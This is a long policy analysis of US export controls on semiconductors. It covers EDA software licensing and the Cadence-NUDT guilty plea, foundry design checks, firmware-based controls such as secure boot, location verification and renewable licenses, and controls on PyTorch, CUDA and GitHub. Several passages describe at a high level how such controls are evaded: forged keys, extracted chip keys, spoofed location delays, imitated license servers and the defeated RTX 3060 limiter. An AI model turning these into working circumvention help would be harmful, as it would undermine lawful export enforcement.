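The BIS rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) places a key that unlocks a program, or renews permission to use it, under the same control as the program. BIS presented this as a clarification, but it settled an argument that sellers might have made. Because a key is only a short piece of data, a seller could have claimed that emailing one to a customer who already had the program was not an export of the program.

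Suppose a company in Shenzhen installs a design tool with a two-year key, and six months later BIS begins to require a license for that tool. The company can use the tool for another 18 months, but the seller then needs a license to renew the key. Time limits let a government partly undo a software export, which it can't do if the software never expires. The rule has no effect on a tool that the customer can still receive without a license.

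Controlling keys also doesn't help if the program stays on the seller's servers, because BIS has not treated such use as an export. The Covington lawyers warned, however, that creating technology with an online program may require a license. An engineer in Shanghai who used a program in California would have to transfer the finished layout to China, and BIS could treat that layout as controlled technology.

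### The cutoff of May 2025

BIS briefly went much further in May 2025. It sent letters to Cadence and Siemens on May 23, and Synopsys received one on May 29. The letter to Cadence required a license for two broad categories of ordinary design software and technology if any party to the sale was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The letter also covered Chinese military users anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use.

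The companies cut off existing customers as well as stopping new sales. Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders, Reuters reported at the time. Cadence and Siemens also cut off existing customers' access to the restricted products, as their later statements about restoring it show. Synopsys (2025) suspended its quarterly and annual forecasts on the day its letter arrived, while Cadence left its forecasts unchanged.

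BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, less than six weeks after the first letters. Synopsys (2025) said the same day that it was working to restore access, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence was doing the same. Tony Hemmelgarn (2025), the head of Siemens's industrial software business, said that the company had restored full access and resumed sales and support by July 3.

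The cost of those weeks is hard to isolate because the companies report revenue by quarter. Cadence's total revenue rose about 20 percent from a year earlier in the quarter ending June 30. In September 2025, Synopsys reported an 8 percent fall in revenue from ready-made circuit designs. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, but he also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of the company's own decisions.

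The episode was too short to show how much damage a cutoff can do. Contracts for design software often last two or three years, so many customers probably held keys that would have outlasted the restrictions. A company halfway through a design can also postpone an update for six weeks, but would struggle to postpone it for two years.

The withdrawal was part of a trade truce in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. That made the military justification less convincing, since neither the software nor its users had changed since May. It also gave Chinese chip designers a strong reason to find other suppliers, because the next trade dispute might last longer.

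### The Cadence case

Cadence agreed on July 28, 2025, to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, less than four weeks after BIS restored the company's access to the Chinese market. The customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which is under China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, for using American parts in the Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

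Cadence's own export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day. But the company's Chinese subsidiary already had a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, which was an alias for NUDT. Cadence's records gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, while the university's campus included 54 Deya Road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence and its subsidiary made at least 56 illegal exports to NUDT under this name by September 2020:

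| What Cadence supplied | Number of exports |
|---|---|
| Design hardware, sold | 10 |
| Design hardware, lent | 22 |
| Design software | 17 |
| Ready-made circuit designs | 7 |

The total value was $45.3 million. Much of the software was ordinary and needed a license only because of the recipient.

The alias "CSCC" barely concealed the university. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees emailed license keys to university addresses, and university staff downloaded programs from Cadence's website. Technicians who installed hardware on the campus knew it was a military site. In October 2019, a sales manager had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

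Commissions possibly connected to CSCC made up almost half of the 2020 pay of the employee who managed the account. For three more senior employees, the share was below 2 percent. Until 2019, Cadence had one export control officer for the whole company.

Cadence's compliance staff found the problem in mid-2020, when a change in BIS's rules on military users led them to review Chinese customers. They could find no public record of CSCC, but the company's own files listed the university email addresses and the campus installations. Cadence ended the relationship in September.

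Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip design company that shared personnel with the university. Phytium was a separate legal entity and signed a statement that its products would not support military products. However, the head of CSCC had told Cadence that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium, and an employee wrote that the two were the same customer. Cadence transferred software and circuit designs to Phytium until February 2021, the month BIS sent Cadence a subpoena. It stopped doing business with Phytium on March 31, about a week before BIS added Phytium to the Entity List too.

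Cadence agreed to a criminal fine of $72.5 million, 20 percent below the maximum because it had cooperated and improved its controls. It also agreed to forfeit $45.3 million and accept three years of probation. BIS imposed a separate penalty of $95 million. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues (2025) calculated in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities as U.S. Semiconductor Design Company Agrees* that the net total was $140.6 million after each agency credited payments to the other. That is about three times the value of the exports and about 3 percent of Cadence's 2024 revenue.

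The case is good evidence that software controls can be enforced against the seller. A smuggler can resell a chip without contacting Nvidia again, but a user of design software keeps asking the seller for keys, downloads and repairs, and each request leaves a record. Cadence could have caught this customer years earlier by comparing the email addresses that received its keys with the names on the Entity List.

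The Cadence case is weaker evidence that such controls keep the software from a determined buyer. NUDT received tools for more than five years after its listing, and the penalty came a decade after the listing. The settlement could not take back the designs the university had produced in the meantime. The government could punish Cadence because the company's headquarters, assets and most of its business are outside China. It would have had much less power over a Chinese reseller.

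### Old copies, pirated copies and Chinese tools

A customer who expects a cutoff can prepare by buying long-term licenses and keeping old versions of the software. These remain useful for designing chips on established manufacturing processes but become less useful as foundries introduce new processes, so the effect of a cutoff grows over several years.

Piracy could extend that time. A pirate can forge a key or alter the program to stop it checking for one, and export law gives the seller no technical means to prevent either. In a 2017 lawsuit, Synopsys accused Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, of running its tools with counterfeit keys; the companies later settled. It is unknown how much Chinese companies rely on pirated copies, because those that use them have reason to hide it. A pirate gets no support and has to crack every new version, which is a serious handicap on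 a chip that takes hundreds of engineers two years to design. But a military laboratory with a few important projects might accept those drawbacks.

Chinese tools would be a more lasting solution. If the three leaders have more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, Chinese and other foreign suppliers share less than 30 percent. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, had revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2024, compared with $6.1 billion for Synopsys. Market share may understate what Chinese tools can do, since customers have had little reason to switch while they could buy the leading ones. Revenue figures also leave out the tools that Huawei makes for its own engineers.

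The evidence on newer Chinese tools is thin. Qiyunfang, an affiliate of Huawei and the equipment maker SiCarrier, announced in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its software, but Xataka noted that nobody had independently verified the number. SEIDA, whose leader used to work for Siemens's EDA business, promised a program for correcting optical distortions by early 2024 but has said little publicly since.

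Researchers at Peking University have built prototype software for a Huawei design method that stacks a chip's logic in several layers. The software optimizes all the layers at once, while conventional tools optimize each one separately. In tests on open-source circuits, the researchers reported 30 percent less internal wiring. The prototype is far from a complete set of commercial tools, but Huawei may not need to copy everything Synopsys sells if it designs its chips differently.

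The Straits Times' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* reported that successive American restrictions had led China's industry to speed up work on alternatives. This is the main drawback of using the control, because Washington can no longer cut off customers who have moved to Chinese tools.

### AI that designs chips

AI models can already write RTL code, operate design programs and correct the errors those programs find. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build a specialized model called GPT-Synopsys. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, then told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026).

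Such a partnership could be legal now that BIS has withdrawn its letters. Synopsys would still need a license to give software or technology to a lab on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, which BIS listed in January 2025. It would also need a license to supply the tools to a customer it knew was designing an advanced chip for a Chinese factory.

The plan could help or hurt US policy. If the Chinese model only operates Synopsys's programs, customers will still need Synopsys's keys, and better tools will give them less reason to switch to other software. But in making the model work, the lab would learn how experienced engineers use those programs, and it could apply the same methods to Chinese ones. BIS could reduce this risk by controlling the training data that Synopsys shares, such as records of past design work, while allowing sales of the finished tool.

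AI may also make it easier to write competing design software. AI agents now write large programs quickly, and much of the theory behind EDA is public. But a new program must still accurately predict how a manufactured circuit will behave, and foundries own the measurements needed to check those predictions. Chinese foundries can supply these measurements for their own processes, so AI may help China most with design tools for chips it makes at home.

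### Checking the design at the foundry

A government can also leave chip design unrestricted but control who may have the chips made. American officials adopted this method after TSMC told them that one of its chips had been found in a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain 7-nanometer AI chips to Chinese customers, according to Capacity's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of 7nm AI chips to China*. The House Select Committee on China says that Huawei obtained millions of such chips in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese design company the committee calls a front. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

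BIS responded in January 2025 by introducing a presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* described three ways to overcome this presumption. A designer with "approved" or "authorized" status could attest that its chip was below the performance limit. The foundry could itself package the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and count the transistors, or an approved packaging company could count them.

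The transistor count is a reasonable test because a powerful AI chip needs many transistors, and it is hard to deceive the company that packages a chip about what is in it. The test also let a Chinese designer without approved status use TSMC's advanced processes for a smaller chip. Some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs as new US rules close manufacturing*.

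According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), the November 2026 rule closed that route for designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, or in many other countries under BIS restrictions, unless they are approved or authorized. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no company from mainland China.

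TSMC responded within days by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Those customers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC also began checking designers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from subsidiaries in Europe or the United States. The company said only that it would comply with the rules. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments.

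The change has affected many chips unrelated to AI. Manufacturers have used 16-nanometer processes for about ten years, and the chips go into phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China while it checked their compliance. BIS could spare many of these customers by again accepting the transistor count for small chips without high-bandwidth memory, but some Chinese designers would then use the exemption for modest AI chips.

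The two methods differ in when they take effect and in what they miss:

| | Control on design software | Check at the foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Who must carry it out | Mainly three EDA companies | A few foundries and their packagers |
| What they can see | Who asks for keys and support | The finished layout and the customer's ownership |
| When it takes effect | Gradually, as keys expire and tools age | With the next batch of chips |
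| What gets past it | Old and pirated copies, Chinese tools | Hidden owners, chips made in China |

For a Chinese company that wants TSMC to make its chip, the foundry check is a stronger control than restricting the design software. Even if the company designed the chip with pirated software, it still has to send TSMC a layout and wait for TSMC to make the chip. The check also lets Synopsys and Cadence keep customers whose chips nobody objects to.

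Controls on design software remain useful for chips that Chinese foundries such as SMIC make with machines they already own. An engineer who asks the software vendor Cadence for help with SMIC's data files reveals where the chip will be made. If the process is advanced, Cadence then has the knowledge that triggers the end-use control, and it needs an export license before it can send the next software key.

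## Using firmware and drivers to control chips after sale

Nvidia supplies the firmware and driver that an H200 needs to run. A government can treat updates to them as controlled items and forbid Nvidia to give them to restricted users. It can also require Nvidia to build a control into the firmware, so that the chip reports its location or stops working unless it has permission. The chip doesn't need a license key, so Nvidia cannot stop it by letting a key expire, as a seller of design software can.

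### Withholding updates

Firmware is software under the EAR, and whether it needs a license depends mainly on who receives it. The Control List entries for software related to advanced chips cover programs for designing or making the chips, so they usually don't cover firmware that merely runs a chip. But most companies on the Entity List cannot receive anything subject to the EAR, including a bug fix, without a license. For other customers, a license exception lets sellers correct errors in software they exported lawfully, as long as the correction adds no new capability. The EAR also forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally, so Nvidia can't knowingly provide updates for a smuggled chip.

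A chip's circuit board stores part of its firmware, and the server maker usually distributes new versions after testing them. Another part comes with the driver, which loads it whenever the server starts. Anyone can download many of Nvidia's data center drivers from its website. Even if Nvidia checked each customer first, a permitted customer could pass an update on to others, because the same update works on every chip of a model. Nvidia could encrypt each update for a single chip, but it would have to know which chips the restricted users hold.

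A server without updates keeps running, but it misses security fixes and error corrections, and in time it becomes incompatible with new operating systems and AI programs. A company that keeps its cluster off the internet can go without security fixes for years.

Hardware failures also accumulate slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American research center, which had to replace about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would lose about 18 in four years. China also has independent repair shops. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one could handle up to 500 a month.

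Chipmaking machines depend on their manufacturers much more than chips do, because the manufacturers' engineers adjust the machines and replace worn parts. The Match Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would use that dependence against Chinese chipmakers. It would restrict sales of etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China. American allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

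An earlier version of the measure would have banned companies such as the Dutch lithography company ASML from servicing restricted machines already in use. Eastland reported that the version cleared for the pending defense bill would let them service those machines with US permission.

Some evidence suggests that cutting off support works slowly. In October 2022, American makers of chipmaking tools withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, to comply with new US rules. Losing service probably raised YMTC's costs, but the company kept producing and later introduced more advanced chips. AI servers need far less attention than chipmaking tools, so withholding their updates should work even more slowly.

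### How a chip checks its firmware

To use firmware as a control, the manufacturer has to prevent the owner from replacing it with a version that lacks the control. Chipmakers do this with signed firmware and a procedure called secure boot:

1. The manufacturer runs the finished firmware through a function that produces a short number, called a hash. Changing even one character of the firmware produces a different hash.
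2. The manufacturer signs the hash with a secret key.
3. When the chip powers on, a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture recalculates the hash. It then checks the signature with a public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
4. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next program in the same way. If it isn't, the chip does not start normally.

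An owner could still try to reinstall older, genuine firmware from before the control existed. To prevent this, a chip can permanently record the lowest version number it will accept. The H100 appears to have such rollback protection, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is probably not secure enough for this purpose, and new chips could be needed.

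Secure boot also doesn't make anyone install an update. If Nvidia released H100 firmware with a location check tomorrow, a smuggler would keep the old version. Nvidia could bundle the check with improvements that customers want, but a control built into new chips at the factory would be much harder to avoid.

### Measuring how far away a chip is

An owner can give a false address and disguise a server's internet address, so proposals for location checks rely on how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

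The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. Making it seem nearer is much harder, because the chip can't sign a random number before receiving it, though a faster route would help a little. Radio signals, and lasers between satellites, travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

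How useful this is depends on the distance to the place the regulator wants to rule out:

| Trusted server in | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Reply must arrive within (fiber) | Reply must arrive within (radio or laser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou, China | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Hanoi | Pingxiang, China | 150 km | 1.5 ms | 1 ms |
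| Seoul | Kaesong, North Korea | 60 km | 0.6 ms | 0.4 ms |

Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay, so even a chip in the same city may take a millisecond or more to reply. The check should therefore work well in Singapore and southern Malaysia, where BIS is worried about diversion, but would work poorly near a land border.

A technical outline, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes a more precise method. The trusted servers measure the usual delays between one another, then use these to convert a chip's delay into a distance. By combining several servers' results, researchers in Europe have located computers to within about 100 km. But the method assumes the signal takes an ordinary route, so a smuggler with a direct private fiber line could get a shorter delay than usual and make a chip seem closer than it is.

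Delaying replies can also help someone cheat if the system calculates a single most likely position. *D-GATE* (2023) describes earlier research in which an attacker could shift a target's calculated position by slowing the signals from selected servers, though at some risk of detection. A simple time limit doesn't have this weakness because a late reply fails the check.

Either method fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer with the copied key while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. The skill and expensive equipment required would deter a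 small reseller more than a state laboratory.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. In tests on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of extra distance. The test would have to be much faster or more predictable before it could support a location check.

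A chip also has to be switched on and connected to the internet to reply. It can't reply from a shipping container, and a smuggler may never connect it. A missing reply therefore has to count as a warning, although the cause may only be a failed server or a firewall blocking the signal. The outline suggests repeating the check over hours or days and keeping a register of where each chip should be.

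Even so, the check is cheap for what it offers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At $30,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 H200s.

Inspectors are more expensive, and smugglers can fool them too. In a 2026 US case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the conspirators sent the real servers to China and then showed inspectors dummies, which had genuine-looking labels but could not have answered a signed challenge. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the best system would combine these signals with a small number of physical inspections.

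### Nvidia's tracking program and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software for data center operators that uses signed data from a chip and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip is in (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

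On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They will have to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, and Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees the next day, as lawmakers investigated whether the company had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

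The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reported that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the total, since Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which generations of chips it covers, or what will happen to a company that refuses.

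The tool's design also limits what auditors can conclude from it. Nvidia explained in a May 2026 technical post that the operator installs a small program on each server. The program sends measurements to Nvidia but cannot change the server's settings. An operator could leave the program off some servers, so BIS would have to compare the program's reports with sales records.

For the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the chip signs the measurements itself and Nvidia compares them with the expected firmware. The tool does not provide this check for the H100 and H200. This seems to be a limitation of the tool more than of the hardware, since Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has already built a rudimentary location check for the H100.

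The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on advanced chips before their export, reexport or in-country transfer. The rule would therefore cover a chip already abroad only if its owner resold it.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described a second phase in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would study protections against tampering and ways to reduce a chip's performance remotely. The government could then require these measures within two years. The Standard added that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

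The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The association's objection already looked weak because Reuters had reported that Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centers, and Nvidia's decision to require the tool has weakened it further.

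Congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defense bill. Eastland described that version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. How much the law achieves could depend on which method is used. If Commerce accepted a signed inventory from the owner, a smuggler could submit a false one, but answering a timed location check would require the real chip or a stolen key.

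A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent an H200 in Malaysia, and the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. The check would help BIS enforce its license requirements for shipments to Southeast Asia, but it would do little to help enforce § 744.24.

### Licenses to run and limits on performance

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

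In one design for a renewable license, the chip would send its identity and a new random number to a license office. If the office approved the owner, it would send back a signed reply containing both, plus the number of hours the chip may run. The chip's firmware would check the signature, count the hours, and slow or stop the chip when they ran out. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old license, and counting hours would prevent the owner from extending a license by setting the server's clock back.

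With such a license, the government could act against a data center even if it never bought another chip. If a Malaysian operator replaced its local customers with a restricted company, BIS could have the office refuse the next renewal. Under a 90-day license, the unauthorized use could continue for up to 90 days. A one-day license would end it sooner, but an outage at the office could then stop thousands of legitimate servers. BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to require this mechanism on all chips, though it might be able to make it a condition of individual export licenses.

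Nvidia already sells software that lets several virtual machines share one chip and requires a renewable license. If the software can't reach a license server, it reduces performance. Users have published a free program that imitates the server. This is possible partly because customers can run the real server on their own premises. The server would be harder to imitate if chips accepted only replies signed with a key held by a secure license office.

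Firmware can also cap performance permanently or until the manufacturer unlocks it. A cap on each chip's speed has much the same effect as selling a weaker chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers limiting how many chips an owner can connect. An owner limited to groups of 64 chips, for example, could still serve many models but would train a large one more slowly. However, chips can also exchange data through ordinary network equipment, so limiting their direct links wouldn't isolate the groups completely.

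### How earlier locks held up

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, Nvidia added a limiter to the new RTX 3060. The limiter was supposed to detect when the card was mining Ether, a cryptocurrency, and halve its speed. Nvidia said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent people from removing the limiter.

A month later, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that disabled the limiter on some systems. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, so Nvidia began selling cards that required a newer driver. In August 2021, a mining program reached about 70 percent of full speed on the newer models. In May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter was introduced, NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of them.

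The earlier workarounds left the signed firmware in place and changed the mining program's behavior so that the limiter reacted less. A limiter for AI training would have a similar weakness, because customers can disguise the training it would have to recognize. A cap on all calculations would avoid this weakness but would also slow permitted work.

Game consoles provide evidence that firmware controls can be broken, but also that they can last for years. In December 2010, researchers showed that Sony had reused a number in its PlayStation 3 signatures that should have been random each time. This let them calculate a secret signing key, which made it possible for owners to run unauthorized software. Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, resisted publicly known attacks of this kind for about ten years.

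Locks on AI chips could therefore last for much of a chip's useful life, but someone running smuggled chips has advantages over a console owner. A console owner has to install Microsoft's updates to play online, whereas a smuggler can keep an AI cluster offline with old firmware. A thousand H200s would also cost about $30 million, so a smuggler could justify spending far more on an attack than a gamer could. But if the attack involved extracting a separate secret key from each chip, the smuggler would have to repeat it a thousand times, unless it revealed a flaw common to all the chips.

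### The dispute over backdoors

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. It demanded documents on an alleged backdoor, a hidden means of access that could let someone disable the chip remotely, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. American lawmakers had already proposed location checks, and the regulator was also concerned about tracking. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

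Nvidia denied the accusation and argued against requiring such controls. Its chief security officer wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in remote controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia chips run in medical scanners, air traffic systems and cars, so an attacker who gained control of a kill switch could do harm far beyond AI.

The post compared these proposals to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device designed to let the US government unlock users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. The post accepted optional software under the user's control, such as a program that finds a lost phone.

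The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replied that location software could not read users' data or monitor their work. Companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming that a chip had been diverted. A software update could also add the location checks, whereas the Clipper Chip required a special device.

This reply works well for a program that only reports a chip's location. Such a program could still contain an ordinary security flaw or reveal where a company keeps its equipment, but neither would let a hacker turn off a hospital's scanner. The reply works much less well for licenses that a chip needs in order to run. An attacker who stole the license office's signing key could authorize smuggled chips, and one who took the office offline could eventually stop every chip that depended on it. A long grace period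 for renewing licenses would reduce the danger from an outage, but would also give smugglers more time to use their chips.

Owners already have to trust Nvidia to some extent, because anyone who obtained its firmware signing key could create a malicious update that the chips would accept. Owners can now choose when to install an update and test it first, but they would lose much of that control under a license that expires.

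Nvidia distinguishes between optional software and imposed controls, but it has blurred that distinction by requiring neoclouds to use its tool. The tool still only reports information, and Nvidia still denies that its chips have a kill switch. Chinese officials have little reason to accept that assurance, because a later firmware update could add functions that an inspection today would not find. Chinese buyers therefore take a risk with American chips, even legally purchased ones, that they would avoid by buying domestic chips.

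## Controlling toolkits, model weights and access to models

A Chinese company that replaces its Nvidia chips with domestic ones must also replace much of the software its programs depend on. Washington could try to exploit that dependence by restricting AI toolkits, and it could also restrict finished models. But suppliers differ greatly in how well they can exclude a user. OpenAI can quickly close the account of an engineer in Shenzhen, but she can keep using a copy of PyTorch she already has.

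### Open-source frameworks

PyTorch is a free framework that Meta created and transferred in 2022 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. An engineer describes a neural network in a few lines of code. PyTorch then calculates how to adjust the weights during training and passes the heavy arithmetic to lower-level software such as CUDA.

PyTorch falls outside the EAR because it is published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published if it is posted on an open website with no restrictions on passing it on. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, this applies to both source code and ready-to-run programs, and European Union law has a similar exclusion. Even a company on the Entity List can therefore download PyTorch without a BIS license.

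US export controls generally exempt published software, but they cover some encryption software and, since 2020, files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make the frame of a gun. The gun rule shows that BIS can write a control for files that are already public. It could try the same with AI frameworks, though the Linux Foundation noted that this would be a major shift in policy and knew of no plans for one. Such a control would probably prompt a lawsuit, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

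Such a control would also achieve little, as GitHub's restrictions in Iran illustrate. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and work on it together, blocked services in Iran in July 2019 to comply with US sanctions, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea* reported that affected users could still reach public and open-source projects, but only for personal communications, not business.

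The users lost paid services and private projects, which only invited people can see. GitHub says in its trade controls policy that it identifies restricted users from sources such as internet addresses and payment history, not nationality. It also believes the law forbids it from letting restricted users download or delete their own private code. But Git, the program GitHub is built on, normally keeps a full copy of a project on each programmer's computer, so many Iranians probably still had their work after losing access to the website.

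An Iranian student could therefore read and copy PyTorch the whole time, but GitHub had blocked private collaboration. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) warned that a lack of foreign software and services made Iranians rely on domestic tools that the state could monitor, which was especially dangerous for dissidents.

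The restrictions on Iran lasted about 18 months. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the company had obtained a license to offer Iranians all its services, free and paid. Blocked persons and some government officials may still lose access, and payment companies may refuse money from Iran. GitHub remains closed to North Korea and offers only limited services in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk. Its competitor GitLab still forbids users to send its software to Iran or Russia without US authorization, according to its *Trade Compliance*.

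A government has more influence over the people who maintain an open-source project than over those who use it. Most AI servers run on Linux, an open-source operating system. In October 2024 the project removed several Russians from its list of maintainers, who review and approve changes to its code. The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025) attributed the removals to US sanctions and noted that one maintainer returned after the project established that he had left his sanctioned employer. The others could still copy, change and use Linux.

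Sanctions can restrict work on public code, because OFAC may regard helping a sanctioned company with its code as a service to it. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) advised that a maintainer can generally accept an unsolicited bug fix from such a company but should not discuss improvements to the fix with it. Accepting code that makes the project run on the company's own processor would probably be a violation. OFAC had not issued clear guidance on any of this.

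The advice about processors would matter a great deal to Huawei, which joined the foundation that runs PyTorch in 2023 and writes the code that connects PyTorch to its Ascend chips. Huawei is on BIS's Entity List, but OFAC has not blocked it, so American maintainers can still work with it on public code. If OFAC blocked Huawei, they would have to stop, and Huawei would have to adapt each new version of PyTorch without their help. This would take more engineering time, but Huawei could keep using PyTorch because it already keeps its Ascend code in a separate add-on and could develop its own version of the framework.

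### What Nvidia could withhold with CUDA

CUDA is easier to restrict because one company makes it. A programmer writes a function, called a kernel, that describes what one thread (a single small stream of work) should do, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. CUDA's compiler turns the kernel into intermediate code called PTX, which the compiler or the driver then turns into instructions for a particular model of chip.

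Most AI engineers rarely write kernels. They use PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia has been improving CUDA since 2007, and a competitor has to match both what Nvidia's libraries do and how fast they run.

Whether CUDA counts as published is debatable. Anyone can download it for free, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* gives "mass market software available as a free download" as a common example of publicly available software. But NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* forbids users to distribute the toolkit as a stand-alone product, although it lets them pass on unmodified parts made for Linux. It also describes the toolkit as subject to US export law and has users confirm that they are not in an embargoed country.

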